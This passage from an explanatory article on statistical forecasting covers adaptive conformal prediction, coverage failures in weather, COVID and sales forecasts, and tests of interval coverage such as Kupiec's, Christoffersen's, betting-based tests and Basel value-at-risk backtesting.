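Here miss_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. The interval at time t uses the 1 − α_t quantile of past scores. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval. A hit raises α_t by 0.05 points. One miss therefore offsets nine hits, the ratio a 90% interval should have.

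A later version applies the same step to the correction c, in units of the outcome:

c_{t+1} = c_t + η · (miss_t − α)

Suppose the warehouse starts with the correction of 12 units from the earlier example and sets the step size η to 10, so that a miss adds 9 units to the correction and a hit subtracts 1. The model's own 90% interval runs from 75 to 150 every day, but demand is much higher from the second day on.

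| Day | Correction c | Reported interval | Demand | Result | Next c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 63 to 162 | 140 | hit | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 64 to 161 | 168 | miss | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 55 to 170 | 175 | miss | 29 |
| 4 | 29 | 46 to 179 | 171 | hit | 28 |
| 5 | 28 | 47 to 178 | 182 | miss | 37 |
| 6 | 37 | 38 to 187 | 176 | hit | 36 |

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the steps. Over T days, c changes by η × (number of misses − αT). In the table that is 10 × (3 − 0.6) = 24, the rise from 12 to 36. Dividing by ηT gives

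miss rate − α = (final c − starting c) / (ηT)

If outcomes have a limited range, c cannot grow forever, because it falls once the interval includes every possible outcome and so never misses. The gap between the miss rate and α therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. Apart from the limited range, the argument assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, not even exchangeability.

The guarantee is weak over short periods. For the original rule, starting at α = 10% with γ = 0.005, Gibbs and Candès's bound on the gap between average and target coverage is 181/T, so guaranteeing average coverage within 1 point of the target takes 18,100 steps, or about 72 years of daily stock prices. Coverage usually converges much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The guarantee also applies only to the long-run average, which even the trivial forecaster described earlier gets right.

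More seriously, misses can cluster even when the average over time is correct. Suppose a 90% interval misses 100 times in 1,000 days, as intended, but 15 of the misses fall in a 30-day crisis. The miss rate is 50% during the crisis and 8.8% on the other days. The adaptive rule reacts only after the first misses, so it can't protect a user who relies on the limit from those misses. A larger step size shortens the delay but makes the intervals swing between too wide and too narrow in quiet periods.

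Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the daily volatility of stock prices. They present results for four stocks, chosen from twelve because a fixed correction clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the mortgage company at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, coverage with the fixed correction fell sharply during the crisis, while coverage with the adaptive rule stayed within the range expected from chance. However, they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. Ten consecutive misses lower coverage over that period by only 2 percentage points, so the test could not rule out short clusters of misses. Coverage with the adaptive rule also swung much further from 90% when they used a score that did not divide each error by the predicted volatility.

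### AI weather forecasts

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, June 2026) applied the adaptive method to three leading weather models. GenCast and AIFS-ENS are AI models, and NeuralGCM combines AI with a physical simulation. Each produces an ensemble of 25 to 56 forecasts. The researchers used the 5% and 95% quantiles of the ensemble as a 90% interval for temperature or rainfall five days ahead, with a separate correction for every point on a global grid. They used data from 2021 for the first calibration and tested on data from 2022 to 2024.

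The uncorrected intervals were too narrow in most cases. After correction, average coverage was almost exactly 90%. It came within 1 point of the target in days and within 0.1 points after about a month. These figures must be averages over many places, because a single place has at most 30 or so daily forecasts in a month and its coverage can change only in steps of about 3 points. A reliable figure for one town would take much longer. A score for the whole forecast distribution, equivalent to averaging the pinball loss over all levels, hardly changed, so the correction didn't achieve its coverage by making the intervals needlessly wide.

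Five-day forecasts also add a delay. The outcome of Monday's forecast arrives on Saturday, so the system issues four more forecasts before it can respond to a miss. Asch and colleagues prove that the long-run guarantee still holds with this delay, though with a slightly larger bound. But a heat wave shorter than five days ends before the system can correct for it.

Coverage was worse on extreme days, when the temperature or rainfall exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date. The correction improved coverage of extreme temperatures without reaching the target, and barely helped with extreme rainfall. Part of the shortfall comes from the selection effect described earlier, because the researchers picked these days by their outcomes. They suggest correcting the two ends of the interval separately. This would also have helped in the warehouse table, where the lower limit fell to 38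 although demand was never low.

### COVID-19 cases at turning points

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined its teams' forecasts into an ensemble that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published each week. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who included the Hub's leaders, reported that the ensemble's 95% intervals one week ahead covered 89% to 92% of outcomes for cases, hospitalizations and deaths. Coverage was below 80% for cases three and four weeks ahead.

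These averages include long periods when the forecasts failed. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts and found that coverage of 95% intervals fell below 50% while cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week intervals missed in more than half of the states and territories. Forecasts were generally too low while cases rose and too high while they fell. A baseline that projected the latest count forward unchanged, with wide intervals, beat most teams in both phases.

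One bad week is weak evidence against a forecast, because outcomes in different states rise and fall together and 50 misses may have a single cause. Reich and colleagues therefore looked for runs of bad weeks in several waves. Their informal rule was that a published forecast should never have more than three consecutive weeks in which its 95% intervals cover less than half of the outcomes. Nearly all the longer-range case forecasts failed to meet it. On 6 September 2021 the Hub shortened its official case forecasts from four weeks ahead to two, and three weeks later it shortened them to one. It also limited hospitalization forecasts to 14 days.

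The remaining case forecasts failed in the next wave. In the last set the CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon. The CDC then stopped posting case forecasts, and the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped accepting them in February 2023.

Reich and colleagues had considered recalibrating the ensemble on its past errors, but feared that the intervals would become too wide to be useful. An adaptive correction could also have been too slow. With the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, a state's 95% interval would have to miss 11 weeks in a row before its working miss rate reached zero, and a wave can peak sooner.

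Deaths were easier to forecast, with 88% coverage even four weeks ahead, probably because reported cases give advance warning of them. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports similar problems for influenza. Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals in the second season fell from 86% one week ahead to 78% four weeks ahead, and it also declined during rapid change. Intervals can still cover the outcome at turning points. The forecasts in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* also mistimed the turns and overshot the peaks, but their intervals, some of them extremely broad, still contained the peaks.

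### Acting only on the best-looking forecasts

Coverage can be misleading even without drift. Suppose an investor has return forecasts for 1,000 shares. True returns have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each forecast equals the true return plus an independent error with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. Returns and errors are normally distributed. An interval of ±16.4 points around each forecast covers 90% of outcomes, with 5% falling above it and 5% below, so coverage passes every overall check.

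The investor buys the ten shares with the highest forecasts. These forecasts are high partly because the shares will have high returns and partly because the forecasts overestimate those returns. The ten forecasts average about 38%, but the returns average 19%, which is below the lower end of the typical interval. On average, the intervals cover fewer than four of the ten returns, and nearly all the returns they miss fall below the interval.

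The forecasts in this example are too extreme, like those of the air pollution and traffic models discussed earlier. If the forecaster halved every forecast and used intervals of ±11.6 points, coverage would be 90% at every forecast value, and picking the highest forecasts would not lower it. When conditional coverage is correct, no selection based only on the features changes coverage. When it is not, choosing the narrowest intervals can also lower coverage, because some may be narrow only because the model underestimates its uncertainty, not because the cases are easy.

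A selection-conditional guarantee requires 90% coverage among the selected cases. This is simple for a fixed rule, such as buying every share with a forecast above 33%. The investor calibrates only on past cases that pass the rule, and the rank argument then holds within that group. For a rule like "the top ten", whether a share passes depends on the other shares on offer. Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren developed a method for such rules. For each selected share, they swap past cases into its place in turn, rerun the selection each time and calibrate only on the past cases that the rule selects.

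In the example, this would widen the intervals for the selected shares from ±16.4 to about ±28 points. But only about ten of 1,000 past cases would pass, which is barely enough for a 90% interval.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a lender's model predicts a 90% upper limit on the amount each applicant will leave unpaid. The lender accepts 70% of applicants, and the limit holds for 92% of them. Rejected applicants never receive a loan, so nobody learns whether their limits would have held. Coverage over all applicants would be about 64% (0.7 × 92%) if all of those limits had failed, and about 94% if all had held. Without further assumptions, the lender can only say that coverage lies between those figures, and more data on accepted applicants won't narrow the range.

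Weighting the accepted applicants can help estimate coverage among the rejected ones if the lender's decisions depended only on recorded features and every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. If the lender accepts 20% of a certain kind of applicant, each accepted one represents four similar rejected ones and gets a weight of 4. If it rejects everyone with a credit score below 600, no accepted applicant can represent that group, so weighting can't estimate its coverage.

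The condition about recorded features fails when, for example, a loan officer rejected applicants because of an impression from an interview. Accepted applicants then differ from rejected ones with the same recorded features. Statisticians handle this with sensitivity analysis, which assumes a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors affected the decision and finds the worst case within that limit. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) applies conformal prediction under such a limit. The resulting guarantee depends on the assumed limit, and the right limit cannot be determined from the lender's data.

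A more direct remedy is for the lender to accept a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject. Accepting 2% of 10,000 such applicants would provide 200 outcomes, enough to estimate coverage for this group to within about 4 percentage points. The lender would lose money on the extra defaults.

Missing outcomes also undermine the adaptive rule, which depends on whether each interval missed. Software that records an unknown outcome as a hit would narrow the intervals slightly each time. Delayed outcomes can cause the same problem temporarily. A week after a hospital forecasts its patients' lengths of stay, only the short stays have ended, and coverage for those patients may differ from coverage for all patients.

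### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the record used to check it. In the first section, demand exceeded the warehouse's upper limit of 130 units on 18 days in 100. If the manager stocks exactly 130 units and records only sales, sales never exceed 130, and the limit appears to have 100% coverage instead of 82%. The manager can still put an upper bound on the miss rate by counting the days when the warehouse sold out, since demand can exceed the stock only on those days, but can't recover how many more units customers wanted.

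In other cases the action changes the outcome itself. If people stay at home because a forecast shows infections rising, cases may fall below the forecast interval. Lopez and colleagues note that people cited the case forecasts as a guide to personal decisions, yet only three of the 26 models they evaluated assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

Even when the public responds to a forecast, an evaluator can still count how often the interval contained the actual outcome. A hospital planning its beds needs this coverage, because its patients arrive after the public has responded. An official deciding whether to impose restrictions needs a forecast of what would happen without them. Once the restrictions are in force, that outcome can't be observed, so comparing the interval with what happened doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

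*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a weighted method for a narrower problem, feedback covariate shift, in which earlier data influence which inputs come next, as when a laboratory uses a model's predictions to choose its next experiment. The method requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same, so it doesn't apply when people's response to a forecast changes that relation.

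Where it is safe, randomly withholding the action can reveal the missing outcomes. The warehouse could stock far more than its limit on randomly chosen days and record full demand. A health agency cannot hide a warning from half the population, but it can calibrate on past forecasts that the public also saw. This works only while people keep responding in the same way, because past errors no longer match new ones if, for example, people stop trusting the warnings.

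## Statistical tests of a coverage claim

Measured coverage varies by chance even when drift, selection and missing outcomes have not distorted the record, so an auditor has to decide how large a gap between claimed and measured coverage justifies rejecting a provider's claim. Suppose a provider claims 90% coverage for an upper limit, and an auditor with 250 outcomes will reject the claim if 34 or more exceed the limit. If the claim is true, about 25 outcomes should exceed the limit, and the auditor will wrongly reject the claim only about 4% of the time. If true coverage is 85%, the auditor will correctly reject the claim about 76% of the time.

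### How many outcomes a test needs

The required number of outcomes depends on two rates that the auditor chooses. The significance level is the chance of rejecting a true claim, and the power is the chance of rejecting a false one. If the provider claims a miss rate of α and the true rate is m, a test with a 5% level and 80% power needs about

n = [ (1.645 · √(α(1 − α)) + 0.84 · √(m(1 − m))) / (m − α) ]²

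outcomes. The test is one-sided, which means that only an excess of misses counts against the claim. For a claimed 10% and a true 15%, n is about 250. (The formula ignores the fact that misses come in whole numbers, which is why the exact power above was 76% rather than 80%.)

| True coverage of a claimed 90% limit | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 88% | 1,470 |
| 89% | 5,730 |

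Testing coverage within groups takes more data. If an auditor runs the 5% test on 20 separate groups and every claim is true, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, so each test runs at a level of 0.25%. The 1.645 in the formula becomes 2.81, and each group needs about 520 outcomes. To get that many from a group that makes up 2% of cases, the auditor needs about 26,000 cases overall. That total is large mainly because the group is small. The correction adds less, and even with 1,000 groups, each would need only about 860 outcomes.

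All these figures assume independent outcomes. Suppose the auditor pools ten stores, and the correlation between two stores' misses on the same day is 0.1. The variance of the miss count is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it would be under independence, so the auditor needs about 475 outcomes instead of 250.

Passing a test on a short record is weak evidence for a coverage claim. With 50 outcomes, a test at the 5% level rejects a claim of 90% coverage only if there are ten or more misses, and a limit with 85% coverage has that many only 21% of the time. A buyer can instead require the provider to show that coverage is above 85%. If true coverage is 90%, the provider needs about 280 outcomes for an 80% chance of succeeding, and a shorter record lowers that chance.

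Very long records have the opposite problem. With 560,000 outcomes, a test will usually reject a claimed 90% if the true coverage is 89.9%, a difference hardly any user would notice. The auditor should therefore set a tolerance beforehand, for example by testing whether coverage is at least 88%.

### Miss rates and clustered misses

Financial economists developed the standard tests for value-at-risk, the loss threshold described earlier. The usual test of the miss rate comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares the probability of the record under the observed miss rate with its probability under the claimed one. For x misses in n outcomes, with m = x/n, the statistic is

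LR = 2 · [ x · ln(m/α) + (n − x) · ln((1 − m)/(1 − α)) ]

The likelihood-ratio statistic is zero when the observed miss rate equals the claimed one, and a value above 3.84 rejects the claim at the 5% level. The test is two-sided, so too few misses can also lead to rejection. For a 90% limit and 250 outcomes, the test does not reject the claim if there are 17 to 34 misses.

The test has little power to detect errors in extreme limits. Over 250 trading days, a 99% limit should miss two or three times, and any count from one to six passes. A limit that misses twice as often as claimed fails the test only about 24% of the time. *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* (1999) identifies low power as the main weakness of such tests. The Basle Committee, whose bank-supervision rules rely on miss counts, describes a range of counts between clear passes and clear failures that are inconclusive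 on their own.

A miss count also doesn't show when the misses happened. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most earlier work tested only average coverage, even where the size of forecast errors clearly varied over time. His tests include one for whether a miss is more likely on the day after another miss. The auditor groups the days by whether the previous day was a miss, calculates the miss rate in each group, and compares how probable the record is under two separate rates and under a single rate.

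Suppose a 90% limit misses on days 31 to 35 and 71 to 75 of a 100-day record. These ten misses match the claimed 10% miss rate exactly, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. The table covers days 2 to 100, because day 1 has no day before it.

| Day before | Hits | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 87 | 2 | 2% |
| Miss | 2 | 8 | 80% |

Christoffersen's statistic is 35.7, far above the same threshold of 3.84. The test would also reject the claim if the misses were much less clustered. If ten misses fell at random over 100 days, about one would directly follow another miss, but four such misses would be enough for rejection.

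The test compares each day only with the day before. If the ten misses fell on alternate days within a single 19-day crisis, none would directly follow another. The statistic would be about 2.3, and the record would pass both tests. The thresholds are also approximations that are most accurate for long records. Wallis (2001) considers the exact distributions of these tests in small samples.

Tests of forecasts made several days ahead need a further adjustment. If an unexpected storm arrives on Wednesday, the forecasts made on Monday and Tuesday for Thursday and Friday may all miss, even though each was right given what the forecaster knew. For forecasts made h days ahead, the auditor should compare only misses at least h days apart.

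### Searching for groups that nobody named

Both tests work on one sequence of hits and misses. To find groups of cases with poor coverage, an auditor can cluster cases with similar features using a standard algorithm such as k-means. The average coverage gap is the mean absolute difference between each cluster's coverage and the target. This measure is noisy when clusters are small. If the target is 90% and every cluster has 50 cases and a true coverage of 90%, the average gap is about 3.4 points by chance alone.

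Worst-slab coverage is a more flexible way to search for cases with low coverage. A slab is the set of cases whose weighted sum of features lies between two limits, for example 0.6 × temperature + 0.8 × price between 1 and 2. The auditor tries many random weightings, ignores slabs that hold less than a set share of the cases, and reports the lowest coverage found. That figure tends to be too pessimistic because it is the minimum of many noisy estimates. In a slab of 150 cases with 90% coverage, the standard error is 2.4 points, so the worst of thousands of slabs can fall nearly 10 points below the target by chance. Choosing the slab on one half of the data and measuring its coverage on the other half removes this bias.

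Braun and colleagues treat the search as a prediction problem, using the classifier of hits and misses described earlier. Its advantage over a constant forecast of 1 − α on held-out cases is what they call the excess risk of the target coverage:

excess risk = average loss of the constant 1 − α, minus average loss of the classifier

Let p(x) be the true coverage for cases with features x, and h(x) the classifier's prediction. With squared error as the loss, the expected difference works out to

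average of (p(x) − (1 − α))² − average of (h(x) − p(x))²

The first term is the average squared gap between conditional coverage and the target. The second is the classifier's error, which cannot be negative, so a poor classifier can only lower the expected result. If the excess risk is above zero by more than chance can explain, conditional coverage fails, regardless of how the auditor built the classifier.

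Braun and colleagues recommend a different loss, which estimates the average absolute gap and asks less of the classifier. It needs to predict only whether coverage is above or below the target. Let "covered" be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Each case then contributes

covered − (1 − α) if the classifier predicts coverage above the target

(1 − α) − covered if it predicts coverage below the target

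In the earlier warehouse example, coverage was 92% for established products and 72% for new ones, which made up a tenth of the total. A classifier that separates the two kinds perfectly scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 18 = 3.6 points, the true average gap. If it misclassifies a fifth of the new products as established, it scores 2.9 points, which understates the gap but is still a valid lower bound.

The measures were compared in a simulation with eight features, only one of which affected how noisy the outcomes were. Intervals of fixed width had 90% coverage overall, but it fell from nearly 100% in the middle of that feature's range to about two thirds at its ends. A second set of intervals had exactly 90% coverage everywhere. The table shows the results with 1,500 test cases.

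| Measure | Fixed-width intervals | Correct intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average gap | 9.8 points | 0 points |
| Excess risk, absolute version | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Average coverage gap over clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% |

The clusters hardly separated the two sets of intervals, because they were formed from all eight features and each mixed quiet cases with noisy ones. Worst-slab coverage revealed the real fault but also indicated a serious one where none existed. The slightly negative excess risk for the correct intervals is consistent with chance. A single case's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the standard error over 1,500 cases is 0.3/√1,500, or about 0.8 points.

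Measures based on the size of the prediction sets also failed, because they test for a link between size and coverage, and fixed-width intervals are all the same size. Grouping cases by their outcomes made the correct intervals look wrong because of the selection effect described earlier.

The simulation gives a flexible classifier an advantage, since seven of the eight features are irrelevant. On eight real datasets, where nobody knows the true gap, Braun and colleagues took the largest excess risk that any classifier found and measured what share of it each method recovered. For the absolute version, clustering recovered 34% on average, LightGBM (a fast method based on decision trees) 69%, and the best classifier 73%. They suggest LightGBM as the default because it took about 2.4 seconds per 1,000 cases on an ordinary processor.

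Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a classifier to predict coverage, but average its predicted gaps directly. For the warehouse, a perfect classifier would show that 10% of cases fall short by 18 points each, which is more informative than an average shortfall of 1.8 points. However, the average predicted gap is not a lower bound on the true gap. If coverage is 90% everywhere and the classifier's predictions are typically 3 points off, the method gives a gap of 3 points where none exists. An auditor can use it to describe a fault, but needs another method to prove the fault exists.

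Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, developed such a method for models that predict the risk of an event. It applies to coverage if the event is a miss and the predicted risk is α for every case. To test whether the miss rate exceeds α by more than a tolerance δ in any group, the auditor takes four steps:

1. On one part of the data, train several models to predict which cases have excess misses.
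2. Sort the remaining cases from the largest predicted excess to the smallest.
3. Going down the list, keep a running total of the actual misses minus the α + δ allowed, weighted by the predicted excess, and record its highest point over all the models.
4. Simulate many records in which every case misses with probability α + δ, and reject the claim if the real total peaks higher than 95% of the simulated ones.

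A total that peaks early suggests a small group with poor coverage, while one that keeps rising suggests a widespread fault. When Feng and colleagues audited a model of hospital readmissions, the total rose briefly and then fell, which pointed to a small group of patients whose risk the model overestimated. In the same test on a classifier of toxic comments, the total rose steadily.

A test of conditional coverage is compatible with the theorem that no method can guarantee such coverage, because the test can only provide evidence against it. The null hypothesis is that the model has conditional coverage. Finding one group with bad coverage is enough to reject that hypothesis, but failing to find one does not establish it.

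### Bounds for many groups at once

When an auditor picks out a group for its low coverage, an ordinary confidence interval for that coverage is misleading, because some of the shortfall was probably bad luck. Computing the interval from fresh data on the group solves the problem. If no fresh data are available, the auditor can compute simultaneous bounds for all the groups. These all hold together with 95% probability, so the bound for the worst group is still valid even though the auditor chose that group after seeing the data.

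If the worst group has 500 outcomes and a measured coverage of 85%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The table gives an upper bound on the group's true coverage, using the same correction as before.

| Groups examined | Upper bound on true coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87.6% |
| 20 | 89.5% |
| 1,000 | 91.2% |

With 20 groups, the auditor can still conclude that the group falls short of 90%, but with 1,000 groups the same result could be due to chance. A provider can use lower bounds in the same way to show that every listed group has at least a certain coverage.

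Dividing the 5% equally is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because their coverages are correlated, as with women over 60 and all people over 60. The bootstrap accounts for this overlap. The auditor resamples the existing cases at random, with replacement, and computes how far each group's coverage moves from its original value, in standard errors. The auditor repeats this many times, records the largest movement across the groups each time, and uses the 95th percentile of those values as the multiplier for every group's bound. The method is approximate and needs a reasonable number of misses in each group, so it is unreliable for very small groups.

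### Testing by betting

The tests so far assume that the auditor fixes the number of outcomes in advance. But people who monitor a live system check the record repeatedly and act when it looks bad, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With an ordinary two-sided 5% test, ten equally spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and that chance approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

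Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, give the example of a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If she notices a strong bias after six months, an ordinary test at that point is no longer valid, because the data influenced when she ran it. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half, and the full-year results may not show it.

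Betting solves this problem. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the provider's claim before each outcome. For a quantile forecast at level τ, let "hit" be 1 if the outcome falls at or below the quantile and 0 if it doesn't. After each outcome, the auditor's wealth becomes

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ · (hit − τ))

The auditor chooses the bet λ before seeing the outcome, and λ must lie in the range −1/(1 − τ) to 1/τ so that wealth cannot go below zero. With a negative λ, the auditor gains when the outcome exceeds the quantile. With a positive λ, the auditor gains when it does not. For a 90% quantile, the limits are −10 and about 1.11. At λ = −10, wealth is multiplied by ten if the outcome exceeds the quantile and falls to zero otherwise.

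If the claim is true, every allowed bet is fair, because hit − τ averages zero. Suppose the auditor plans to stop as soon as wealth reaches 20, and this happens with probability P. Average wealth at the end is then at least 20 × P. No strategy can raise average wealth above its starting value of 1 in a fair game, so P is at most 1/20. An auditor who rejects the claim when wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true claim, however often the auditor looks and whenever the monitoring ends. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939, and it does not require independent outcomes or stable conditions.

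How quickly a false claim fails depends on the bets. If the true coverage is p, Antonov and colleagues show that wealth grows fastest on average with

λ = (p − τ) / (τ(1 − τ))

For a 90% quantile that covers only 80%, the bet is −1.11. A miss multiplies wealth by 2 and a hit multiplies it by 0.89, so the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln 0.89 = 0.044 per outcome. For wealth to reach 20, its logarithm must grow by ln 20 = 3.0, which takes about 70 outcomes at this rate.

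The warehouse had two misses in its first ten days, on days 3 and 8. Those ten days would turn one unit into 2² × 0.89⁸ = 1.56, which is very weak evidence against the coverage claim. If the same ten days kept repeating, wealth would first pass 20 on day 63.

The fixed-size test also needed about 70 outcomes for this case, but the comparison favors betting because the auditor already knew the true coverage. If the true coverage were 85%, the best bet would take about 245 outcomes on average to reject the claim, while an auditor who kept betting as if it were 80% would need nearly 800. Betting as if coverage were 80% through 100 days of correct 90% coverage would typically shrink the auditor's wealth to about 0.03. If coverage then fell to 80%, rejecting the claim would take about 150 more outcomes instead of 70. In practice, the auditor learns the bet from past outcomes and bets little while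 the record looks good, which limits both the delay from a wrong bet and the wealth lost while coverage is correct.

A test that lets the auditor stop at any time also requires stronger evidence to reject a coverage claim. If a record only just fails Kupiec's test, the best constant bet, chosen with hindsight, would have multiplied the auditor's money by only 6.8.

Betting tests can show when a fault develops as well as whether one exists. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) ran them on monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They bet on each outcome's percentile within its forecast distribution, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 if the forecasts are calibrated. Calibration failed in distinct episodes. Bayesian vector autoregressions, for example, were overconfident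 during the financial crisis in the United States and during the euro area's inflation surge after the pandemic. Conventional tests on the whole record often missed such episodes.

Their longer forecasts overlap, so multiplying all the bets together is not valid. For forecasts h months ahead, they split the record into h series, each using every hth month, and average the highest wealth that each series has reached. They then multiply the threshold by e · ln(h), where e is about 2.72. At 12 months, a 5% test rejects calibration only if this average reaches about 135, instead of 20. The euro area had at most 175 monthly forecasts, or about 15 outcomes in each of the 12 series, so a pass at that horizon is very weak evidence of calibration.

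### An audit of store-sales forecasts

A bet can also depend on features known before the outcome. Antonov and colleagues let the auditor use, for example,

λ = b₀ + b₁ (if there is a promotion) + b₂ (if it is a Saturday)

and adjust the three coefficients after each outcome. The 5% guarantee still holds, because the auditor sets every bet before the outcome is known. If the model keeps making errors that such a formula can exploit, the researchers prove that the expected time to detect them is finite. The coefficients also show where the fault lies. A negative b₁, for instance, means that the auditor is betting on more misses during promotions.

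They first checked the method on 1,000 simulated sales series of 1,460 days each, using the true quantiles as forecasts. The false alarm rate stayed close to the allowed 5%. They then audited Chronos-2, a forecasting model discussed earlier, on daily sales from 1,115 stores of the Rossmann chain. The model forecast one day ahead at 21 quantile levels, from 1% to 99%, and the typical store had 391 forecasts.

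Betting tests of average coverage alone rarely rejected the quantiles near the middle of the distribution. Tests that used promotions or Saturdays rejected them far more often, and these two features gave the strongest evidence of any tried. With so many stores, a perfect model would fail in up to about 56 of them at the 5% level, so the rejection rate is more informative than the result for any single store. Chronos-2 had received the promotion calendar and the Saturday indicator as inputs, so it had the information needed to set correct quantiles on those days but did not use it properly.

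A second model, Moirai-2, failed more often for every feature. On simulated sales, its average coverage was also wrong at most levels, so even the simplest test detected the problem.

Using every feature at once did not always work best, since an auditor with more coefficients takes longer to learn them. The researchers also gave each of 18 specialised tests its own account and averaged their wealth. An average of fair games is fair, so the threshold stays at 20. If only one test detects a fault, its account has to reach 360 to bring the average to 20. Because wealth grows exponentially, this takes only about twice as many outcomes as reaching 20. Running the 18 tests separately and reporting whichever one reached 20 would not keep the false alarm rate at 5%.

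The simple version of the test requires outcomes that almost never equal the quantile exactly. Products that rarely sell don't meet this condition. A correct quantile of zero covers more of their outcomes than its stated level, so the auditor would make money betting against a correct forecast. For such data, Antonov and colleagues split the money between two accounts. One is used to bet that too many outcomes fall strictly below the quantile, and the other that too few fall at or below it. Neither bet has an advantage against a correct forecast. In their simulation of products with low sales, the simple test raised too many false alarms and the two-account version did not.

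### Faults that an auditor can never detect

Suppose a store holds promotions on a random 20% of days. Its 90% quantile covers 70% of outcomes on those days and 95% on the others, so average coverage is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95% = 90%. For an auditor who sees only the hits and misses, the chance of a hit is 90% every day regardless of past results, so no bet has an advantage, however much data there is. An auditor who also has the promotion calendar can bet on misses during promotions and on hits at other times. With the best bets, wealth reaches 20 after about 70 days.

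Antonov and colleagues prove in general that if a forecast is calibrated given everything the auditor knows, every betting strategy open to that auditor is a fair game, even if the forecast is badly wrong given information that others have. The auditor's wealth then reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, and its logarithm does not tend to grow. In their example, a wholesaler audits a retailer's demand forecasts and knows total sales and past errors, but not the retailer's promotion calendar.

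Past results sometimes contain part of the missing information. If promotions last a week, a miss today means a promotion is more likely tomorrow, and misses cluster. The auditor can then bet on another miss after each one, which applies Christoffersen's idea to betting. In simulations with correct average coverage, where each result depended on the one before, a constant bet usually detected no problem in 1,460 rounds, while bets that used the previous result often detected one quickly.

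A coverage test cannot detect faults that only features left out of the test would reveal, so finding them requires better information. An auditor who reports that a forecast passed should therefore list the features used in the test.

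## Who audits a coverage claim, and with what access

Statistical tests assume that the auditor has a complete and honest record. In practice, the provider usually keeps the record and often decides which part of it to publish. Bank supervisors have the longest experience with this problem, because they have checked banks' loss limits since the 1990s by counting how often losses exceed them.

### Counting misses at banks

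A bank that uses its own model to set capital for trading risk must forecast each day's 99% value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of an international rulebook for bank supervisors, requires the bank to compare its last 250 daily forecasts, about a year of trading, with the losses that followed. The number of days on which the loss exceeded the forecast determines a multiplier on the bank's capital requirement.

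| Zone | Misses in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

Ten misses raise the bank's capital multiplier by a third, and the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use its model. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the size of the penalties. Five misses in 250 days suggest coverage of 98% instead of 99%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% quantile is about 1.13 times the 98% quantile, so the multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.50 × 1.13, or about 1.70. The same calculation gives every other multiplier to within 0.02. A penalised bank therefore holds roughly the capital it would have held if its limits had been right, although heavier tails would require a larger increase.

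The test's error rates follow from the binomial distribution if the days are independent. A sound model, with a true miss rate of 1%, has a 10.8% chance of five or more misses, which would put it outside the green zone. If the true miss rate is 2%, twice what it should be, the model still has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone with four or fewer misses.

| Misses that trigger action | Sound model flagged | 98% coverage escapes | 97% coverage escapes | 95% coverage escapes |
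|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the Basel Committee rejected a single pass mark. Before acting on a result in the amber zone, the supervisor should encourage the bank to present more information about its model. Repeating the count each year catches more weak models but also flags more sound ones. If the years are independent, a weak model with 98% coverage has a 19% chance of staying in the green zone two years running, while a sound model has a 68% chance of leaving it at least once in ten years.

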